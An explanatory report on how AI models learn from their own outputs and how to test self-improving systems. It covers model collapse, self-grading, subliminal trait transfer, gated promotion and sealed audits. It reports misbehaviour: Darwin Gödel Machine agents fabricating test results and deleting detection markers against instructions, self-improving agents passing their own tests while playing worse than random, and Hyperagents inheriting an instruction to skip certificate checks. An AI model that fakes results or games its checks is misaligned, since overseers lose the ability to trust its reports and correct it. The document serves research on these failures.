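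Research on expertise suggests why experienced managers might disagree. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regular patterns and gives experts enough feedback to learn them. A manager who reorganises a company may wait years for the result, and never finds out what a different plan would have achieved. Detailed written standards can make judges more consistent. Goldfarb and colleagues, who sell such evaluations through the company Forum AI, had two experts use written standards to judge whether AI answers about the news were neutral. They report an agreement of 0.72 between the two, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But judges who agree can still be wrong if the standards are wrong. In the business study, no company carried out any of the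 competing plans, so the grades show which answers experienced people preferred, but not which would have worked.

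## What happens when a model learns from its own outputs and judgements?

Expert judges are slow and expensive. A model can write thousands of answers in the time a person takes to grade one, and it can also grade them, so developers have good reason to train models on their own outputs. The effect of this training depends on how developers select the outputs and on whether anything outside the model corrects its mistakes.

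### Refitting a bell curve

In the simplest case, a model learns from human data and generates a new dataset, with nobody selecting among its outputs. The next model learns from that dataset alone, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. It can happen even when the model is exactly the right kind for the data, such as a bell curve fitted to data that follows a bell curve.

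Suppose the current curve has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. In each round, a program draws $n$ samples from it, computes their average $\bar x$, and fits a new curve whose variance is the average squared distance of the samples from $\bar x$. By simple algebra,

$$\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2=\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2-n(\bar x-\mu)^2.$$

The first sum on the right has an expected value of $n\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ samples has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the last term has an expected value of $\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n$ gives the expected variance of the new curve:

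$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{\text{new}}^2]=\frac{n\sigma^2-\sigma^2}{n}=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\sigma^2.$$

The new curve is slightly too narrow because samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. With 100 samples per round, the expected variance falls by 1% each round. After 100 rounds it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original, and after 500 rounds it is below 1%.

Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which keeps the expected variance constant. Yet Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel out. For example, a quantity that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends at 75% of its original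 value. With 100 samples, a typical run loses about 1% of its variance per round, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average constant.

The centre of the curve also moves. With the corrected formula, its expected squared distance from the original mean after 100 rounds equals the original variance, so the curve can end up too narrow and in the wrong place.

Larger samples slow collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of rounds before a bell curve collapses grows roughly in proportion to the sample size $n$. They found a similar pattern for words when each model only copies word frequencies. A word that occurs $\lambda$ times in the original text then has at least a $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$ chance of surviving $k$ rounds, so a word that occurs 1,000 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 1,000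 rounds. A word that occurs once has about a 37% chance of vanishing in the next round, and it cannot come back, because its probability is then zero.

### The original experiments and the reply

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue every 64-token passage in the training set, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. By the fifth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a remark about translation into more than 100 languages. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each round, performance dropped only slightly.

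Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that, even without the original data, the error on real text rose, then fell somewhat and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The text-generation method probably also contributed to the loss of variety, because it searched for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) responded to findings that Shumailov and colleagues had first released in 2023. They argued that developers keep their old data when they train new models. They trained series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, the loss on the original kind of story rose from round to round. When the researchers added the new stories to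 all the earlier data, the loss stayed level or fell. Dataset size explained only part of the difference, because an equally large set of purely synthetic stories still made the models worse, though more slowly.

A model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data shows why. Take the error of the first model as one unit. If each new dataset replaces the last, every round adds another unit. If the data accumulate, the new batch in round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the total, so its noise adds only $1/i^2$ units of squared error. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 units with replacement and about 1.6 with accumulation, and it can never exceed

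$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64.$$

If each round uses a purely synthetic dataset, and the dataset grows by a fixed amount each round, the error is about 5.2 units after 100 rounds and keeps growing without limit.

Even with accumulation, the error of an image model trained on faces rose slowly. The generated faces kept major differences, such as gender, but lost details such as glasses. The language experiment also provides little evidence about human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories.

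### When does keeping human data work?

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare data. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. One group called this collapse, while another cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2024 reply, consider the catastrophic forms unlikely because developers keep adding data. They take the loss of rare data more seriously.

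Researchers disagree about whether old human data are enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites proofs that accumulating data keeps the error bounded in simple models, but it also cites researchers who argue that accumulation only delays collapse and that each round may need fresh human data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with purely synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable.

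The share of fresh data needed depends on the model. In the bell-curve example, replacing 10 of the 100 samples each round with fresh ones from the original curve stops the decline in expected variance, which settles at about 95% of its original value. But *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that 10% fresh data was too little for a diffusion model, whose outputs became more scattered each round. Fresh data only has to correct sampling error in a fitted bell curve, but in a neural network it also has to correct errors in learning the shape of the distribution.

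These remedies assume someone can tell human data from synthetic data. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that existing methods require developers to control the training loop, know which model generated the data, or have labels. A developer who collects text from the web may have none of these. Much of that text may also come from other companies' models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) found little earlier research on the long-term effects of this kind of training.

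### Filtering by the model's own scores

Most developers do not train on everything a model writes. They select the better outputs, and if no proof checker or human judge is available, they can ask the model to do the selecting. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this helps. If $J(f)$ is the average quality of model $f$'s answers, and $f_w$ is the distribution of its answers after filtering or reweighting by its own scores, the generation–verification gap is

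$$\text{gap}=J(f_w)-J(f).$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. When it checks its answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The accepted answers are then right

$$\frac{0.6\times0.8}{0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.4}=75\%$$

of the time, so the gap is 15 percentage points. For a single question, the gap equals the covariance between weight and quality, divided by the average weight. A model that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a gap of zero, however strict it is, and a model that prefers its wrong answers has a negative gap.

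Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models with up to 72 billion parameters. On school-level mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from almost every method of checking their answers. With the more reliable methods, the gain as a share of the room left for improvement (the relative gap) grew with the amount of computing used in pretraining. The gain itself showed no such trend, since a model already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point.

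The gap also depended on the task. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, a model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% and gained 17 points from filtering, while smaller models in the same family gained almost nothing. Sudoku solutions are easy to check in principle, but a model still has to be able to check them. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model in that family, including one that answered 41% correctly.

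Repeating the process soon stopped helping. The researchers trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on the answers they had accepted, then had them generate and check new ones. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in large models as in small ones. The share of questions answered correctly at the first attempt rose, but the share with at least one correct answer in many attempts fell. Part of the first-round improvement in the two smaller models came from following the required answer format, so higher scores did not always reflect better reasoning.

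### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "sharpening" for the way a model can improve without learning anything new from outside. The model already scores good answers relatively highly but does not reliably produce them. Training makes it produce the answers it rates highly more often.

The simplest score is the probability that the model gives to a whole answer. Suppose a model begins with A 60% of the time and then chooses equally among three endings, giving each of those answers a probability of 20%. It begins with B 40% of the time and nearly always finishes the same way, giving one answer a probability of 36%. If the model always takes the most probable next step, it begins with A and produces an answer with a probability of only 20%. A program that draws 50 complete answers and keeps the most probable will almost certainly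 return the 36% answer. In general, calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard.

Huang and colleagues tried this with 50 samples on seven models and six tasks, and it often gave better results than choosing the most probable token at each step. On a set of mathematics problems, one model assigned noticeably higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. Training on the selected answers can produce the same benefit without drawing 50 samples each time.

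The formula for rewards with a KL penalty shows the limits of this method. If the reward is $\log\pi_0(y)$, the log of the model's own probability, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\log\pi_0(y)/\beta}=\pi_0(y)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

This is the usual temperature rule applied to whole answers, with a temperature of $\beta/(1+\beta)$. Sharpening therefore makes the model's most common answer more common even when it is wrong, as a low temperature does in the chess example.

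Sharpening brings out what the model already contains, so it cannot supply a missing fact. Self-play in Go is different because the rules determine who won, whatever the program expected. A model can also learn more from human text it has already trained on. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) reports that a model improved its general abilities by generating extra pretraining data from a fixed collection of human text, without learning from a stronger model. That result is consistent with this account of sharpening, since the collection may contain patterns that ordinary pretraining had not fully used.

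### Recognising a fact without being able to recall it

Experiments by Song and colleagues seemed to show almost no gap for trivia, but later work found one that opens and closes during training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and fine-tuned eight models on ten differently worded sentences about each. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could answer the corresponding question. With more training, they usually learned to do both and the gap closed. The training loss did not show when this was happening.

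The researchers then continued training on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. When the researchers instead replaced an answer with a new one, the models produced the new answer but accepted both as correct. The new sentences did not state that the old answer was wrong. A model in this state is a poor filter for training data because it can approve outdated answers that it would no longer produce.

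Larger commercial models showed a similar pattern. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right about half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If two people disagreed and one was right, it would therefore accept only the right person's answer about 70% of the time and only the wrong person's about 2% of the time. In self-training, however, the model must produce the correct answer itself, and it may be worse at rejecting its own mistakes than other people's. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether training on self-selected facts helps.

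### When the writer is also the judge

A model that judges its own answers may accept an error for the same reason it made the error. Suppose it starts out with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. On 80% of the questions, it is twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. On the other 20%, it has a mistaken belief and is twice as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. In each round, it trains on the answers it accepts and learns to reproduce them exactly, while its standards for accepting answers stay the same.

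| Rounds | Right where it judges well | Right where it judges badly | Right overall | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 43% | 69% | 100% |
| 3 | 92% | 16% | 77% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 98% | 4% | 79% | 99% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 80% | 82% |

The overall score rises every round and levels off at 80%, while the model's confidence in its wrong answers to the remaining questions approaches certainty. More rounds cannot correct these mistakes, and the model's own grades do not reveal them, because it grades its outputs more and more favourably. An agent that writes its own tests can miss its errors in the same way. The review *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes how faulty self-assessment can similarly strengthen a false belief when models revise their answers.

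A second model can help only where its errors differ from the first model's. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered more than 90% of questions about stock-market data correctly, but both failed on the same question more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If each model were wrong on 10% of questions, both would be wrong on 1% by chance, and double that rate would be 2%. A second judge would still catch most of the errors, but fewer than one would expect from its accuracy.

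### Self-rewarding models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta tested whether a model could improve at both writing answers and grading them. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on human-written answers and model-written grading examples. They kept only the grading examples whose scores agreed with human rankings. A chat version of Llama 2, which was not trained further, wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote several answers to each prompt and scored each one out of 5. The researchers then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answers to its lowest-scoring ones, and used the resulting model to write and grade answers in the next round.

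Over three versions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. Its agreement with human rankings of answers also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%, although training after the first version included no further examples of grading checked against human rankings. So a model's judgement can improve along with its writing, at least for a few rounds.

The size of the gain in writing is less certain. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and the average answer more than doubled in length between the first and third versions. AI judges often favour longer answers, so some of the higher win rate may be due to length. Three versions also give little evidence of what would happen after thirty.

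When models in Song and colleagues' experiments scored their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score for every model was 10. If scores bunch at the top, good and bad answers get similar scores, which leaves little difference for training to use.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Filtering by content can miss changes that no reader would notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on what was left. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model named the owl 12% of the time, and the fine-tuned copy more than 60%.

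The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher they had made harmful by training it on insecure code. Even after they removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, the student gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions. Students trained on numbers from normal teachers did so less than 1% of the time. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests the numbers did not contain a message that any reader could decode.

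A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how this can work. Its output on number tasks is $a+b$, its liking for owls is $a$, and both parameters start at zero. Training the teacher to like owls raises $a$ to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. A student that also starts at zero is then trained to match that number output. Training adjusts both parameters equally and stops at $a=b=0.5$, so the student acquires half of the teacher's liking for owls without seeing any data about owls. If a differently built student stored its liking for owls in a parameter that the number task did not use, training on the numbers would not change that liking.

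Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. Suppose a teacher and student start from the same parameters, and the teacher has taken one small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its parameters cannot move away from the teacher's. Developers often start a new version of a model from the same base model as the old one and train it on the old one's outputs, so an unintended trait could pass to the new version through data that had passed every filter.

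### Three kinds of drift

Drift is change from one version to the next that is not an improvement by the intended standard, even if the measured score rises. Learning from its own outputs and judgements can make a model lose variety, repeat its errors more often or judge by a different standard. A single average score can hide all of these changes.

Variety is lost when the bell curve narrows or glasses disappear from generated faces. The remaining outputs may be as good as before, or better on average. Developers can detect the loss by looking for rare kinds of output or comparing success over many attempts, as in the last column of the table. Keeping human data in the training set helps because it still contains the rare cases.

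To catch errors that a model amplifies by learning from its own outputs, developers need questions whose answers they know independently. A model can keep its variety on most subjects while becoming more certain of one false belief, and adding human data won't correct a mistake that people also make. Developers must also look at the results for separate groups of questions, because the average in the table rises throughout and doesn't reveal such errors.

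An altered judge can raise scores without any change in the answers. Suppose a model's average grade for its own work rises from 7 to 8 between versions. Developers can have both versions grade both sets of answers:

| | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old version's grades | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| New version's grades | 7.9 | 8.0 |

Here, the improvement is only 0.1 under either judge, and the other 0.9 comes from the change of judge. We cannot tell from the comparison which judge is right. The new judge may score answers too highly, or it may have stopped penalising good answers that the old one misinterpreted.

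## How can tests show that a successor is an improvement?

When two versions of a model grade each other's answers, the grades cannot show which version judges better. A game avoids this problem because its rules determine who wins. A developer can have a successor play the current version many times and replace the current version only if the successor wins often enough. A rule that determines whether a successor replaces the current version is called a gate.

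### AlphaGo Zero's 400-game gate

When DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, it tested a new candidate network after every 1,000 training steps. The candidate played 400 games of Go against the best network so far and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. The best network also produced the self-play games from which later candidates learned, so promoting a weaker one would have lowered the quality of the training data.

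DeepMind set the threshold above 50% so that noise alone would not promote a candidate. If two players are equally strong and their games are independent, the number of wins in 400 games averages 200, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{400\times0.5\times0.5}=10.$$

A score of 220 wins, exactly 55%, is therefore two standard deviations above average. About 1 in 40 equally strong candidates wins at least 220 games by luck, and about 1 in 50 wins at least the 221 needed to pass.

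| Candidate's true win rate | Chance of passing the gate |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.002% |
| 48% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 52% | 11% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 60% | 98% |

The gate almost always stops a weaker candidate, but it also turns away most candidates that are slightly better.

A 2% chance of promoting a candidate by luck adds up over hundreds of candidates. A run of 700,000 training steps produces 700 candidates, and if none were stronger than the current best, about 14 would still pass. Each would appear to be at least 35 Elo points stronger, so a rating that added up these results would rise by about 500 points without any progress.

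Requiring 239 wins would keep the chance of even one lucky promotion among the 700 below 5%, but a candidate with a true win rate of 55% would then pass only 3% of the time. Playing 25 times as many games, 10,000 per candidate, and requiring a 52% win rate would lower the chance of any lucky promotion to about 2%, and the better candidate would almost always pass.

These figures also assume that the games are independent. In AlphaGo Zero's test matches, both players always chose the move ranked highest in their search, so some games may have been similar. If the 400 games gave only as much information as 100 independent ones, about 1 in 6 equally strong candidates would pass.

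### Three players who beat each other in a circle

Playing more games does not help when winning a match is the wrong test. Suppose that B beats A in 60% of their games, C beats B in 60%, and A beats C in 60%. If A is the current best, B has a 98% chance of passing the gate. C can then replace B, and A can replace C. Each promotion looks like a gain of 70 Elo points, but after three of them the program is back where it started, and the cycle can repeat forever. Longer matches would only make each promotion more certain, because each winner usually beats the player it replaces.

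Circles like this exist in Go. Researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo. That program would easily pass a 55% gate against KataGo, but it can lose to ordinary amateurs, whom KataGo can beat.

A developer can guard against such a circle by making each candidate play all earlier versions. C would then fail, because it wins only 40% of its games against A. This test protects only against circles that include those earlier versions, and it could reject a candidate that improved against every opponent except one old version. Developers can also test candidates against outside opponents. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won 60 online games in a row against professionals.

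### Why AlphaZero had no gate

DeepMind dropped the gate in AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by the same general method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that AlphaZero keeps a single network and updates it continually instead of waiting for each round of training to finish. The latest network always generates the next self-play games, even if an earlier one was stronger.

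AlphaZero, which had no gate, won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained with one for three days. So self-play can work without a gate. The result does not show that the gate was useless, because the two programs also differed in other ways, including the size of their training batches and their use of the Go board's symmetries.

A gate may also matter less in self-play because later games can correct an update that weakens the network. An agent that rewrites its own code needs some other source of correction.

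### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent that improves its own program. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. The new agent relies on test results instead of proofs. Its language models stay fixed, and it edits the software around them, such as its tools and the steps it follows.

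The system keeps an archive of versions, which starts with one simple agent. Each new version arises as follows:

1. A fixed procedure picks a parent from the archive. It favours versions with high scores and few existing children, but every version has some chance.
2. The parent studies records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a new version of its code.
3. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts more. In the run on SWE-bench Verified, versions that passed this first stage attempted 60 tasks in all. A version that solved over 40% of those and ranked in the top two went on to 200.
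4. Every version that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The last rule makes this gate much looser than AlphaGo Zero's. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents. A gate that required every child to beat its parent would have discarded both, so the best agent would not have been produced.

After 80 new versions, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the first. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks the system had used to select versions, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The full-set score is a better estimate because a score of 38% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and picking the highest of many scores favours lucky ones. However, the full set still includes the original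 50 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gains carried over to conditions not used in the selection. When they replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. The reverse test was less convincing. The agent developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce on 200 tasks.

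Some of the changes gave the agent better tools, such as one for replacing a particular piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. Others had the agent attempt a task several times and use a model to pick the best result. This makes the agent more useful, but part of the gain may come from using more computation on each task.

The researchers also found two serious faults. One was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when its input grew very long, sometimes wrote out a test command and a list of passing results as ordinary text, although no test had run. They then used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a fix, and scored each version from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided making up tool results. To detect made-up results, they inserted markers in the record whenever a tool ran. If the model's own text contained those markers, it was imitating a tool.

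One version scored 1.67 without cheating, for example by removing invented tool results from its output. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two changes in its ancestry, by removing the markers that the detector looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could then still invent results without being detected. The agents could not see the detection code while editing themselves, and the researchers saw this kind of cheating more often when the code was visible.

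### Agents that write their own tests

The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine chose its programming tasks, but many agents write their own tests for deciding whether to keep a change. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works on five Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man.

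Each run began with a weak program for playing one game and a few tests of that program. A language model then edited both over ten rounds. It saw the results of its own tests, which the researchers converted to a self-score between 0 and 1. They measured real performance separately, in 30 games the model never saw. These games included changes such as the console sometimes repeating the previous action, so a program that relied on perfect timing could fail.

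Seven models each worked on all five games. All 35 runs ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 of the final programs played worse than random moves. Six of those 15 were Pong programs that were hardly worse, with the lowest possible score of −21 compared with −20.7 for random play. Other failures were clearer, such as GPT-5.5's Seaquest program, which had a perfect self-score of 1.00 but scored 0 in the game, compared with 68.4 for random play.

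Some models never found a good program, and others found one but then made it worse. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. It passed nearly 100% of its own tests throughout.

#### A limit on any gate

Guo and colleagues derived a bound on how well a gate can work when it uses only evidence that the agent can see. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of this evidence for harmless updates and $P_-$ the distribution for harmful ones. A gate accepts an update when the evidence falls in some set $S$. It wrongly rejects a harmless update with probability $\alpha=1-P_+(S)$ and wrongly accepts a harmful one with probability $\beta=P_-(S)$. Adding the two gives

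$$\alpha+\beta=1-\big[P_+(S)-P_-(S)\big]\;\geq\;1-\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set.

Suppose that 95% of harmless updates and 90% of harmful ones pass the agent's tests, and that the gate has no other evidence. A gate that accepts every update that passes wrongly rejects 5% of harmless updates and wrongly accepts 90% of harmful ones. A gate that rejects everything wrongly rejects 100% of harmless updates and accepts no harmful ones. No rule can bring the sum of these two error rates below 95%, because harmful updates pass almost as often as harmless ones. This limit is the same whether or not the agent is honest. An agent's own tests can still be good, and good tests would lower the limit by separating the two kinds of update much better.

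#### The sealed audit

The researchers then added a gate that the agent could neither edit nor inspect, here called the sealed audit. It has the old and new programs play a fixed set of hidden games, separate from those used for the final measurement. If $b$ is the old program's average score and $c$ the new one's, the audit accepts the new program when

$$c\geq b-\max(\delta_{\min},\,\rho|b|).$$

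The constants $\delta_{\min}$ and $\rho$ set how large a loss the audit tolerates, so a series of small losses could still add up. The agent learns only whether the audit accepted its update. After a rejection, the system restores both the old program and the old tests.

On Breakout, all six models in the main comparison ended with better programs when the audit was in place. The table gives average hidden scores over three runs. People score about 30 on average.

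| Model | No gate | Sealed audit | Same audit, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

GPT-5.5's average rose from 7.4 to 15.2, while its self-score was 1.00 in both cases. Each model had only three runs, and results varied widely between them, so the pattern across models is stronger evidence than any single row. In 12 comparisons on three other games, the audit gave a better result in nine, a tie in two and a slightly worse result in one.

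Revealing the audit's scores never helped and often hurt, perhaps because the agents began to write programs to score well on the audit, an example of Goodhart's law. Two simpler safeguards also failed. One let the agent change its tests only by making them stricter, but stricter tests can still cover the wrong situations. The other required the program to beat a trivial opponent. With either safeguard, four of the six models did worse than with none.

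A further comparison weakens the case for an outside audit. In the main experiment, the number of updates a model proposed could differ between conditions. When the researchers gave four models equal numbers of proposals, the average hidden score was 7.7 with no gate and 15.4 with the audit. A gate that used the agent's own tests and restored the old version after a failure reached 13.9, about four fifths of the audit's gain, without any outside evidence. In this test, being able to reject an update and restore the old version seems to have mattered more than who wrote the checks.

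The audit can also be wrong, because it uses only a sample of games. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the audit accepted an update that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, although hidden performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the program stayed at the lower level.

### One update, an inherited gain or a better way of improving

A single before-and-after test cannot support every claim that people make about self-improving systems. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from October 2026, separate three claims that need different evidence. They describe a system with the equations

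$$h_{t+1}=\mathcal{A}_{B_t}(h_t,E_{t+1}),\qquad (B_{t+1},U_{t+1})=U_t(B_t,h_{t+1},F_{t+1}).$$

Here $h$ is how the system does its tasks, $B$ is the rules by which it learns, and $U$ is the procedure that revises those rules. $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning process, $E$ is new experience and $F$ is feedback. For a coding agent, an instruction to run tests before submitting work belongs to $h$, a rule for choosing which past attempts to train on belongs to $B$, and a procedure for finding better selection rules belongs to $U$.

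| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This update is an improvement | A comparison of the system before and after the change, on tests of the intended ability |
| Later versions keep the gain | New tests of later versions, showing that they still have the change, use it and benefit from it |
| The system has become better at improving itself | A comparison of the updates that the old and new improvement procedures produce from the same starting point, with equal resources |

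An accepted update can do well on the first kind of test and still harm later versions. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with Hyperagents, a system that can edit both an agent and the procedure that improves it. The experimenters included tasks with websites whose security certificates were not signed by a trusted authority. In response, the system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further development on clean tasks.

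The third claim is the hardest to test. Suppose an old improvement procedure raised an agent's score from 40 to 50, and a new one then raised it from 50 to 58. The second gain may be smaller because the easy improvements had already been made, so it does not show that the new procedure is worse. A fair test would start both procedures from the agent that scores 50. If the old one reached 55 and the new one 58 with the same budget, the new procedure would have gained three more points than the old one. The budget has to include failed attempts and the resources used to develop the new procedure. Otherwise a system may look better at improving itself only because it tried more often.

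Few experiments meet this standard. SICA, a coding agent that edits itself, rose from 17% to a peak of 53% on 50 SWE-bench tasks over 15 edits. But the experiment did not include a run in which the original agent made all the edits, so it cannot show whether the agent became a better editor. Pu and colleagues find stronger evidence in two other projects. Hyperagents compared editable and fixed improvement procedures over the same number of rounds. Evo² compared trained and untrained versions of the model that proposes changes, keeping the rest of the system fixed, but its cost comparison left out the training.

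There is some evidence of this kind for the Darwin Gödel Machine too. When the first agent made every change, instead of each new version making its own, progress slowed early. Zhang and colleagues still assume that a better coder is better at improving itself, so they select parents partly by their coding scores. That may overlook a mediocre coder whose descendants would score very well. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a follow-up, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides the search with a measure for a whole clade, meaning a version and its descendants.

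Pu and colleagues recommend separate test sets for developing changes, deciding which to accept and reporting the result. If the third set influences later changes, it is no longer independent. They also describe a benchmark that repeatedly rescores an unchanged agent. If the agent's score varies by three points between runs, a successor's three-point gain may be noise.

### Measuring distance from the starting model

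Comparing scores can miss changes that nobody thought to test for. *SAHOO*, short for Safeguarded Alignment for High-Order Optimization Objectives, therefore combines a quality score with a measure of how much the outputs have changed. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, revise its work for up to 20 cycles on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful answering. They compared each new output with the one from the start:

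$$\text{drift index}=0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}}+0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}+0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}}+0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}.$$

Each $\Delta$ measures one kind of change. The researchers fitted the weights to human judgements on a few calibration tasks, and treated an index above 0.44 as a warning. Average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming, from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics and from 0.678 to 0.704 in truthful answering. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.36 in all three areas.

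A low index is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. To measure change in meaning, the researchers turned each output into a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity $s$ of the two lists, which is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for unrelated ones. The change in meaning is $(1-s)/2$, so a completely unrelated answer scores 0.5 and adds $0.38\times0.5=0.19$ to the index. A structural feature such as length counts as fully changed once it has doubled, and doubling every such feature would add 0.21. Reformatting an answer can therefore raise the index more than replacing it with one on another subject, and neither change alone would trigger the warning.

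The index also measures change in any direction, so it rises when the model corrects a wrong answer and stays at zero when the model repeats the same wrong answer. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a fault the starting model already had.

Their other safeguards are easier to interpret. One checks explicit constraints, such as a ban on invented facts, and another estimates the risk of losing earlier gains. The constraint checks found 170 violations in truthful answering, 91 of them fabrications, and none in programming or mathematics. The average drift index for truthful answering was 0.354, only slightly higher than for the other two subjects, so it was a poor indicator of these failures.

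The experiment cannot show that the safeguards limited drift, because the researchers did not run the same process without them. Some reported figures also conflict. The paper gives the share of tasks that reached a stable result as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, and the number of calibration tasks as both 6 and 18.

### What Anthropic and METR publish

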